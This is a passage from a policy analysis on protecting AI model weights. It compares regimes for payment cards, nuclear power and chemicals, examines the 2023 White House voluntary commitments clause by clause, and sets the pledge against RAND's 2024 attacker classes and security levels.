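In response to widespread fraud in the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. Two years later they founded a council to maintain it.

A shop's contract with the bank that handles its card payments requires it to follow the standard. If the shop does not, the card companies can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. Mitch and colleagues note that banks, merchants and payment processors sit on the council's board of advisers. But merchants can only advise, and a shop that rejects the terms has to stop taking cards, which few shops can afford. So most of the companies that had to follow the minimum did not write it.

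PCI DSS has twelve requirements, which are much more specific than the chemical industry's code. They include controls on who can reach a network, exact maps of where card data travels, and specific tests of whether the protections work. Mitch and colleagues think the standard can be this detailed because shops, processors and banks all handle the same kind of data. A company that cannot meet a requirement as written may use another measure if it shows that the result is equally secure.

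Many companies struggle to keep meeting the standard. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells PCI DSS assessments, has published the share of organisations that met every requirement when its assessors made an interim check between annual validations. That share was about 55 percent in 2016, 37 percent in 2018, 28 percent in 2019 and 43 percent in 2020. The trend is less reliable than the general picture, because Verizon's customers are not a random sample and vary from year to year. Verizon also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about compliance. Still, compliance this low means that the minimum requires more than many companies do when no assessor is due. Downs and colleagues warned that high compliance may only show that the rules are easy to meet, and PCI DSS is close to the opposite case.

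Companies that pass can also be insecure. The American retailer Target obtained its certificate in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some of the automatic scanners used to find weaknesses in companies' networks did not consistently detect known flaws. As a result, companies with serious unresolved problems sometimes received certificates. One security expert told them that companies under detailed rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they finish it.

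Defenders of PCI DSS say that companies lose card data because they stop complying. Verizon reported that its investigators had never found a company fully compliant at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an investigator who knows thieves got in will look hard for a lapse, and with so many detailed rules there is nearly always one to find. But the defenders are right that a yearly audit cannot show what a company does during the rest of the year. Both sides can agree that the number of certificates overstates how many shops are well protected.

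### Nuclear utilities inspected each other with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, referring to the utilities' position after the accident. Another accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them, so each company's future depended on how well the others ran their reactors.

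INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives hear about each other's grades in private, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose businesses that plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, which gives utilities a financial reason to take part. The utilities wrote their own standards, which exceeded the legal minimum.

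INPO membership was formally voluntary, but a utility that ignored INPO would have risked higher insurance costs and trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then inspected the plants itself and ordered one to shut down. The utilities could start with quiet pressure on each other because they all knew the regulator could impose much harsher penalties.

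According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency reactor shutdowns did become much rarer in the 1980s. But all the American nuclear utilities belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement was due to peer review.

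King and Lenox suggest why INPO did better than Responsible Care. It had fewer companies to deal with, government regulation had reduced competition between them, and it was backed by a regulator that Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They propose that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders, whether a regulator or independent certifiers. They present this as a hypothesis, since two industries are not much to generalise from. The regulator was not enough alone either, because Three Mile Island was operating under its licence when the 1979 accident happened.

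### A court can reject an industry's common practice

A shared minimum can also help a company defend itself against a lawsuit. King and Lenox point out that after an accident a company could cite its membership of a programme to show that it had followed accepted practice and so was not negligent. In 1932 an American appeals court limited that defence in a case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*.

Four years earlier, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The government's weather service had broadcast a forecast of worsening winds, and other tugs that received it took shelter, but the *T.J. Hooper* and its companion had no working radio receivers. Only one tug company supplied its boats with receivers at the time, and the rest left that to their crews. If the law had required only the care that was common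 among tug owners, the owner would have had a good defence.

Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument. He accepted that usual practice is often reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care the law requires. The court held that the tugs were unseaworthy without working receivers and that their owner was liable for the losses.

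By this reasoning, an AI company that lost its weights could not excuse itself simply by showing that its rivals' security was just as weak, or that they had all agreed to a weak minimum. But the judgment helps less with weights than it did with barges. The coal's owners knew they had lost it and could sue the tug's owner. If a state steals a model and uses it against the public years later, the victims may never learn where it came from. Hand also thought a good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, so it was easy to call a tug owner careless for not having one. Protection against a foreign intelligence service is very expensive, and a court might be slower to require it when no competitor has it. A judgment also comes after the loss, so it can punish weak security but cannot set a level for companies to meet beforehand.

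### What AI labs have in common with these industries

The study by Mitch and colleagues covers electricity, payment cards, nuclear regulation, chemical plant security, health records, government cloud services and two sets of rules for defence contractors. They found that the regimes worked less well when one of four elements was weak: an authority with enough staff and legal power, clear requirements, independent checks, and consequences for companies that fell short.

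Weak checks on compliance were a common problem. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care providers to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also let its contractors certify themselves, and in 2019 auditors found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The department now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Self-certification is cheap, but these cases make it hard to trust without some outside audits.

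Some regimes also weakened over time. The number of investigators for health records fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches increased sharply. The cyber security guidance for high-risk chemical plants went more than a decade without an update, and the legal authority for the chemical plant programme expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce it. Regulators seldom used their harshest penalties. They usually gave a company a plan and a timetable for fixing problems, which Mitch and colleagues regard as the purpose of enforcement.

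Mitch and colleagues could not establish which kind of regime makes companies most secure, because few companies publish how well their defences perform. Their evidence mostly covers whether companies followed the rules. A regime can get companies to follow its rules and still fail to stop thieves, as PCI DSS shows.

The table compares what a company faced in each industry with what a lab faces under a voluntary pledge.

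| Industry | What refusing would cost | Who checked | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, up to 2000 | Membership of the trade association | The company itself | The association, which expelled nobody |
| Electricity, since 2008 | Breaking federal law | The company, then auditors | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC |
| Payment cards | The ability to take card payments | Approved assessors, or the company itself if small | Card companies, through the banks |
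| Nuclear power | Higher insurance costs and trouble with the regulator | Teams including staff from other utilities | The regulator |
| AI labs under a voluntary pledge | Some bad publicity | Mostly the lab itself | Nobody |

Of the four industries, labs that make a pledge most resemble the chemical companies of the 1990s. There are far fewer frontier labs than chemical companies, though, and Mitch and colleagues think this could make it easier to design rules that suit each lab. Most labs can also afford strict security, whereas Mitch and colleagues found that the cost of compliance drove some small firms out of defence contracting.

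The labs are more like the nuclear utilities in number, but they compete much harder. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading labs who said the companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down. A nuclear utility lost little when a rival learned to run its plant better, but a lab that lets a competitor's team inspect its security has to worry about what else the team will see. Peer review on the nuclear model would therefore probably need inspectors from outside the industry.

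The labs also have less reason to police one another than utilities do. A failure at one utility can black out its neighbours, so they have a direct interest in its security. A thief who steals one lab's weights gets no closer to the other labs' weights, though those labs might face a new competitor or share the blame if the public starts to distrust the industry. Mitch and colleagues think that shared standards could protect the labs' common reputation. King and Lenox were wary of that motive in the chemical industry, where the trade association could protect its members by improving public opinion of them without reducing pollution.

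A reactor accident or a chemical leak is also hard to hide, whereas many thefts by states never become public. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in industries without compulsory reporting. No comparable record exists for attempted thefts of model weights, and a lab may not know when its weights have been stolen.

Nobody has the power over the labs that card companies have over shops. Even conditions on federal contracts bind only the labs that want those contracts. Cloud companies could demand better security from the labs that depend on them, but Google trains its models in its own data centres, and cloud companies that invest in labs or build competing models may not judge security impartially.

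## The White House pledge of 2023, clause by clause

Seven AI companies made the first joint promise to protect model weights on 21 July 2023. It was the third of eight voluntary commitments that their executives joined President Biden at the White House to announce. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection was a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. The other commitments cover matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated images and reporting what models can do.

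Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Few of the later signatories were frontier labs. Nvidia mainly sells processors, Scale AI prepares training data and Palantir sells data analysis software. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign, so the pledge never covered every company with weights worth stealing.

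### A first step until regulation came

Officials presented the pledge as a stopgap. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains the July commitments, calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reports that Biden described the commitments as "real" and "concrete". PBS reported that they were an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress. In KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised to use every lever the federal government had to enforce them, and added that legislation was still necessary. The agreements gave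 him little means of enforcing them, because they set no consequence for a company that fell short.

The companies also called the pledge a beginning. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, described the commitments as an important first step and a model for other governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they created a foundation. Both statements appear in *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Times also saw two less public aims, which were to forestall or shape regulation by policing themselves and to show that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. At the time, European regulators were close to adopting AI laws, and members of Congress had proposed licences for AI companies but were far from agreement.

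A company that hopes to head off a law needs a promise that looks serious, and one that wants to appear responsible mostly needs to sign. Neither aim requires the pledge to change how the company guards its weights.

In 2024 the stopgap was still the main policy. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the United States had no binding rules to make companies follow through. Several people told Transformer that the pledge had nonetheless been a good first step, because it was quicker and more flexible than legislation and let officials see prototypes of possible policies. Others doubted that it was enough. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expected the industry to eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

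The pledge also leaves open which regulations would end it. A company could argue that a state law on weight security, such as the Illinois act of 2026, releases it from the third commitment.

### Three duties, each with the company as judge

The signatories promise to "invest in" cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards. A company can keep that promise by spending money, even if the money achieves nothing, so the strength of the commitment depends on its details. These are a general principle, that companies will treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property for their business, and three duties.

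The most concrete duty is to give access to the weights only to people "whose job function requires it". An inspector with the company's records could count the people who have access and ask why each of them needs it. But the company decides what a job requires, so a lab that lets 300 researchers copy the weights because they all run experiments could claim to comply, as could a lab that lets ten people use them under supervision.

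Companies must also set up a "robust insider threat detection program" to detect employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights. It has to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so the standard for each company depends on how well it already protects its own secrets. Two companies can therefore comply with very different programmes, and one that guards its trade secrets badly may guard the weights just as badly.

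This yardstick can still force some companies to improve. Google and Microsoft have many older secrets, such as source code and methods for ranking search results. If one of their research teams guarded less carefully against insider threats than the rest of the company did, the team would have to catch up. The yardstick is much less useful for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose weights were probably already its most valuable secret in 2023, because the company would be comparing the protection of its weights with itself.

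Even the best protection a company gives its secrets may fail against a state. In the week before the announcement, Microsoft was dealing with a Chinese government hack of American officials' private emails. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, China had stolen or otherwise obtained a private key for authenticating emails, one of the company's most closely guarded pieces of code. Microsoft could have satisfied the pledge by protecting its weights as well as it protected that key, and still lost them.

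Treating weights as intellectual property is also a problem. A company decides how much to spend on protecting a trade secret by asking what it would lose if a rival got it. A stolen AI model could also harm people who have no stake in the company, and the company has no commercial reason to count that harm. FERC, the energy regulator, ordered the phrase "reasonable business judgment" removed from the electric utilities' standards for the same reason, but nobody could give such an order to the companies that signed the pledge.

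The remaining duty is to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of an unsanctioned release. It sensibly covers weights in use as well as in storage, and leaks as well as thefts. But each company decides what is appropriate, and almost any precaution reduces the risk a little.

None of the duties specifies which attackers the defences must stop, so a programme that would catch only a careless contractor could count as robust, as could one that would catch a trained spy. The companies need not test their defences or show anyone evidence that they work. The July document describes the companies as making the commitments immediately but sets no deadline for fulfilling them, so a company could still be building its insider programme two years later without breaking the pledge's timetable.

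Other commitments in the pledge are more specific. The testing commitment lists the dangers that companies must look for, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can copy themselves. The reporting commitment requires companies to publish a report, including safety test results, for every significant new public release of a model in scope. So the companies were willing to accept some specific duties. Secrecy explains why the weights commitment requires no public report, but not why it names no attacker, because a lab reveals little by promising to resist organised criminals or foreign spies.

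The New York Times made a similar complaint on the day of the announcement. It called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said each company could interpret them differently. It found the security promises unspecific and pointed out that the companies had an interest in protecting their intellectual property anyway. It also cited experts who said the commitments reflected what the companies already did. If that was true of the weights commitment, signing it changed nothing in July 2023. But the article does not name the experts or distinguish between the eight commitments, so it is weak evidence about weights.

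Even an exact commitment to prevent theft would not have covered what a company should do after one. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compares the July pledge with frameworks that security specialists use to check whether an organisation has covered its risks. It finds the commitments promising but sees significant room for more, including on monitoring and incident response after a model's release. This omission is serious for weights. The companies promised to work toward sharing information about threats, but the pledge contains no clear duty to report a theft to the government or anyone else.

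### Which models the pledge covered

The weights commitment applies only to models within the pledge's scope, which the White House changed between July and September. The July text covers models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. When the pledge was announced, the commitment therefore did not cover the weights of the best models already on the market, including GPT-4.

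The July scope also left out models that were catching up. If Google had trained a model better than PaLM 2 but no better than GPT-4, the pledge would not have covered its weights. Most companies that signed in September were unlikely to beat GPT-4 soon, so under the July wording their promises about particular models would have covered almost nothing.

The September text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers only models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. It therefore includes the next flagship of a company that trails the leaders, but excludes every signatory's existing best model and any smaller or cheaper model the signatory might build afterwards.

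| Model | July 2023 scope | September 2023 scope |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory's best model already on the market | Out | Out |
| A new model better than the signatory's best but behind the industry's best | Out | In |
| A new model better than any on the market | In | In |
| A new model weaker than the signatory's best | Out | Out |

The September scope protects better against theft, because a model slightly behind the best is still very useful to steal. But it applied to the new signatories, several of which were not frontier labs. The companies most likely to build valuable models had signed the narrower text.

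The word "current" is ambiguous in both versions. If it means current at the time of signing, the scope grew quickly, because many later models were better than GPT-4 was in July 2023. If it means current when a company builds a model, the July text covers only models that set a new record, and a lab that was always a close second would never have to protect anything.

"Unreleased" is also unclear. It most naturally means that the company has not published the weights, so the duty to protect them would continue after customers start using the model. But the July text lists GPT-4 among "currently released models", although OpenAI had never published its weights. If a model counts as released once it is on sale, the duty could end at launch, just as the company starts copying the weights to more machines to serve customers. The drafters probably meant the first reading, since the commitment's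 heading refers to weights that are "proprietary and unreleased", but a company that wanted to do less could still argue for the second.

The September text kept the weights commitment word for word but was looser elsewhere. It added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and it qualified the promises on testing and information sharing with references to privacy law, regulations and contracts. Each company measures the weights duty by its own practice, which may already have suited the newcomers, though this is a guess about the drafting.

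### What the signatories disclosed by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared companies' public disclosures with the whole pledge. They turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all sixteen companies. They counted only information that a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. They reviewed hundreds of documents, found partly with an AI search tool, and generally judged each company by its flagship model. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, and all four discussed any disagreements.

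The average company met just over half of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 out of 30, and Apple met only four. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 at zero. Its three indicators follow the three duties, and no company showed that it met all three.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access |
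|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| The other eleven | No | No | No |

The five companies that earned any marks all signed in July 2023. The seven companies that signed that month earned 8 of a possible 21 marks, or 38 percent, and the nine that signed later earned none.

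The published paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the main text. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues awarded all three marks by default because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. With those marks, the sixteen companies have 11 out of 48, or 22.9 percent, and ten companies are at zero. Without them, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17 percent, and eleven companies are at zero. The figures of 17 percent and eleven companies go together, and they are the better ones to use because Palantir's marks were not based on its security. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 18 percent for the remaining fifteen.

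Some of the zeros are easy to defend. The pledge did not require companies to publish anything about how they protected weights, and firms have good reasons to keep this secret. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Google scored below Anthropic, a much smaller and younger company, but that alone is no reason to think Google's weights were easier to steal. The researchers found no published account of weight security in the training of Google's Gemini models, and general statements about a company's security did not earn a mark.

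Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it, but argue that because at least one company met each indicator, the others could probably disclose as much without harm. This argument works well for simple facts. A thief learns very little from hearing that a company has an insider threat programme, yet only Anthropic had made clear that it had one. The argument is weaker for descriptions of the secure environment itself, where the useful details are also the sensitive ones.

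Another defence is that some signatories hardly develop models. The researchers agree that stronger security for weights made little sense for such companies, and they recommend that future commitments either suit each company or apply to a particular role in the industry. This defence covers Palantir, but it is weaker for IBM and Nvidia, which train models. Both sell security services to customers, but the researchers could not find a clear statement that either applied the same protections to its own models.

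The scores are also harder to interpret for companies that publish their weights. The commitment covers only unreleased weights, and Meta, IBM and Nvidia let anyone download the flagship models on which the researchers judged them. A company still has to guard weights until it publishes them, and may keep other models private. Meta said it intended to introduce insider threat detection, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

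High scores are also weak evidence. Anthropic earned its mark for insider threats because its published safety policy indicated that a programme existed, but that doesn't show the programme would catch anyone. One company's claim to be "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models" nearly repeats the pledge and came without proof.

The two scorers agreed at first on 363 of the 480 judgments, about 76 percent, and the researchers name the pledge's ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. Assessments of OpenAI's bug bounty programme also differed. Transformer reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, while Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with including them. The programme may have changed in between, or the two may have read it differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses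 labs' safety work, told Transformer that the pledge's language on bounties was so loose that even a scheme that excluded many model problems arguably complied.

So the study cannot show how the companies rank by how hard their weights are to steal, or which lab is least protected. It is much better evidence that outsiders could not check whether the companies kept the promise. More than a year after most companies signed, four researchers searched carefully and could not establish that any frontier lab had kept all three parts of the weights commitment.

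### Whether the companies would have signed something stricter

Only the people in the talks know what each company would have refused, so whether the pledge could have been stricter is a matter of inference. The answer also depends on the kind of strictness, because a clearer promise, a checked promise and a much higher level of security would have placed very different burdens on the companies.

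The promise on weights could probably have been clearer. The signatories accepted a list of specific dangers in the testing commitment, and existing security standards could have supplied similar detail for weights. Ee and colleagues point out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's standards agency, had already published a catalogue of about 1,000 detailed security controls. The agency had also published guidance on defending against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded attackers, often states, who break into a network and stay there. These documents were not written for AI, and Ee and colleagues wanted a similar catalogue for frontier models. But weights are files on computers, so much of the general advice applies to them. The pledge could have named some of these controls, or at least the kind of attacker that companies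 should plan for.

Most of the seven companies would probably also have agreed to have their promises checked, if the checking had stayed private. A confidential report to a government agency or a visit from an auditor would not have exposed security details to attackers, as publishing them could. The large companies already dealt with auditors for other purposes. Inflection was a start-up and might have struggled with the work, but the White House could have given it more time or lighter requirements, since the companies did not all need the same duties. In 2024 the White House secured separate voluntary commitments on sexual images made without consent. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft took on different duties in those commitments because they run different services.

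Some of the seven companies might have signed a promise to withstand state attackers if it had a distant deadline, but I doubt that all of them would have. Going by the Financial Times report on their security reviews, OpenAI and Anthropic apparently still could not withstand such attackers in 2026.

The government's bargaining position was also weak. Congress was far from agreeing on a law, so a company that walked out would mostly have risked bad publicity, which it could have answered by calling the text unreasonable. A precise promise is riskier for a company than a loose one, because critics and regulators can show when it has been broken. The administration wanted to act quickly and with many signatories, and each company it wanted to add was another whose objections counted.

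The weights commitment fits Underdal's law, under which the least enthusiastic party limits what everyone can agree on, but it does not prove that the law was at work. It would look much the same if one company had refused anything stronger, if several had, or if nobody had objected and the drafters had lacked the time or expertise to write more. Earlier drafts could distinguish these cases. The case for a veto would be strong if an earlier version had named attackers or required audits, and the phrase about each company's own trade secrets had replaced it after an objection.

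Both versions of the White House pledge allow individual companies to make additional commitments, so a lab willing to accept more than the shared text could promise more on its own.

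## The five security levels of 2024 and the distance from the pledge

The White House pledge named no attacker, so nobody could say how much security it required. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level that would probably stop each one. The first seven companies had signed the pledge ten months earlier, so its drafters could not have used these levels. The levels can still be used to estimate which attackers the promised security would stop.

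### How RAND built the levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two insider threat specialists. Nearly half of the experts worked for companies that a strict minimum would affect. They knew what labs can manage, but they had some reason to prefer cheaper measures.

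After defining the classes of attacker, the researchers listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four categories cover what most people think of as hacking: running unauthorised code on a company's machines, using stolen or guessed credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way round it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and other access to protected networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Nearly all 38 have precedents. The researchers included an attack without public evidence only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several vouched for non-public cases.

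The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even without reaching them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers chose scores near the centre of opinion rather than exact averages and revised them after workshops. They disregarded an opinion only when evidence of real attacks directly contradicted it.

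These scores largely determined the levels. The researchers put each defence into the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it stops, counting any score above 1 as feasible. They then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that one failure would not expose everything. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

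The lower levels are more reliable than the higher ones. The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but disagreed much more about states. They also disagreed more about physical intrusion, suppliers and human spies than about ordinary hacking. RAND suspects that its scores are, if anything, too low, because states conceal their best methods and reuse them. For example, a state that already owns a secret web browser flaw worth $500,000 pays very little to use it again, so a company can't assume that the price will deter an attack.

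### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the people, time and money behind a single operation, so the same government can run operations in more than one class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect the methods behind AI models, reuses the definitions unchanged.

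| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
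| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades |

OC3 covers both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs. A researcher has much less money and expertise than a gang, but can already reach systems that the gang would have to break into. RAND groups them because a solid defence against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

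The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Frequency matters because a defence that usually works can still fail over many attempts. If a lab's defences stop 95 percent of OC4 operations and ten such operations target the lab in one year, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent.

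### What each level adds

Each security level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition is an outcome, so a system meets SL3, for example, if it can probably stop OC3 attackers. The benchmark lists the minimum measures that experts estimate such a system would need, and it includes all the measures from the levels below.

SL1 is ordinary good practice. The weights are mostly in the guarded data centres of commercial cloud companies. The lab encrypts them, gives access only to relevant groups of employees, and logs which account used them and when. Staff with sensitive access need a second proof of identity besides a password. RAND thinks this would stop only the most trivial attackers.

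At SL2 a company does the basics thoroughly. It keeps the weights only on servers, and it either prevents stray copies on its network or regularly searches for them. Employees need a physical security key to work with the weights. Outside specialists must test the system before the company considers it secure. The company also reports known or suspected severe breaches to law enforcement, which the pledge did not clearly require. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

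At SL3, a company assumes that an attacker may already have unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or by posing as one. It runs an insider threat programme and keeps the weights in a few central places, where researchers cannot copy them freely. Even authorised users can no longer read the weights directly. They can work through software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, use a computer cut off from every network, or run any code they like on a secure machine that releases very little data.

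RAND's example of the last option allows each researcher one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a 1,000-gigabyte model. A thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file, which reduces the time to about eight years. Several people could also pool their allowances, so the company needs a limit on the total as well. RAND's example of a total is less than 1 percent of the weights a year, or under 10 gigabytes for this model. One researcher's allowance comes to 12 gigabytes a year, so companies need to adjust the example figures to the size of their own models.

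SL4 is the first level intended to defend against state attackers. The company isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave, because a software limit is no longer trustworthy at this level. It also uses confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The company must also vet its investors, occasionally test its employees' integrity, and have four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. RAND warns that removing this many ways in reduces productivity and convenience much more than the measures at lower levels do.

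At SL5 the weights are on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Everyone who enters the facility is supervised, and the company either makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. The protection has eight independent layers and must match what the American government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to find the cause of a serious fault that has interrupted the service.

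### The pledge's three duties against the levels

The table lists the three duties in the White House commitment on weights. For each duty, it gives the lowest security level whose benchmark includes a measure that would plausibly satisfy that duty, and the measures that higher levels add.

| Duty in the pledge | Lowest matching level | Matching measure | What higher levels add |
|---|---|---|---|
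| Limit access to people "whose job function requires it" | SL1 | Only relevant groups of employees have access | SL2: physical security keys. SL3: no direct reading of the file. SL5: supervised access for everyone |
| Run a "robust insider threat detection program" | SL3 | An insider threat programme | SL4: an advanced programme and occasional integrity tests |
| Store and use weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | SL1 | Encrypted weights, mostly in guarded data centres | SL2: servers only. SL3: a few central locations. SL4: isolated storage and hardware limits on output. SL5: a completely isolated network |

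A company could therefore satisfy the duties on access and storage with measures meant to stop amateurs. The pledge lets each company judge what is "appropriately" secure, so it certainly requires only SL1. The word could also be read more strictly, to rule out an environment open to criminal gangs. The text does not call for SL4 or SL5, and it does not mention isolated storage, limits on how much data can leave, or attackers working for a government.

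The insider duty is much more demanding and goes beyond SL2, because the benchmarks first include an insider programme at SL3. It is still weaker than it looks, because it is measured against how the company protects its own trade secrets. An insider programme alone also does not put a company at SL3, which requires everything else in the SL1, SL2 and SL3 benchmarks. For example, someone unable to abuse a job at the company might still find a copy of the weights on a laptop. This duty was probably the part of the weights commitment that forced companies to improve in 2023, if any part did, although Wang and colleagues found clear public evidence of such a programme only at Anthropic.

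The access duty bears on one of the hardest disputes among RAND's experts. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively reduces the number of people with access, for instance to a few dozen at most. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to restrict what authorised people can do with the weights, so that more people can work on the model safely. The pledge limits who has access but does not mention what they can do with the weights.

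Even a pledge that required SL5 for weights would not have protected the methods that labs use to build models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A thief who learns those methods can apply them to several generations of models. The methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest that a company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods if it thought the weights were the likelier target.

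### What RAND does not claim

RAND states that its benchmarks are meant to inform security teams and are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A team may reach the same result with other measures. Not every expert supports every conclusion, and RAND expected the benchmarks to need correction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Both studies describe what an organisation would probably need to stop a given attacker, but not which attacker it ought to stop.

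Anyone who writes "SL3" into a shared minimum has to specify whether it means the measures in the benchmark or the level's definition, which is that the system would probably stop a crime syndicate. An auditor can check the measures but cannot easily check the definition, and a company could have every measure in place and still have a weakness that a good thief would find. If the minimum refers to the measures, someone has to keep the list up to date. In the case of the American chemical plants in the earlier chapter, nobody did so for more than a decade.

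RAND's experts nearly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly more or slightly less, or a few measures added or removed. For SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what would work at all. A shared minimum at SL2 or SL3 could therefore use RAND's benchmark with modest changes, but writing one at SL4 would require settling questions that the experts could not.

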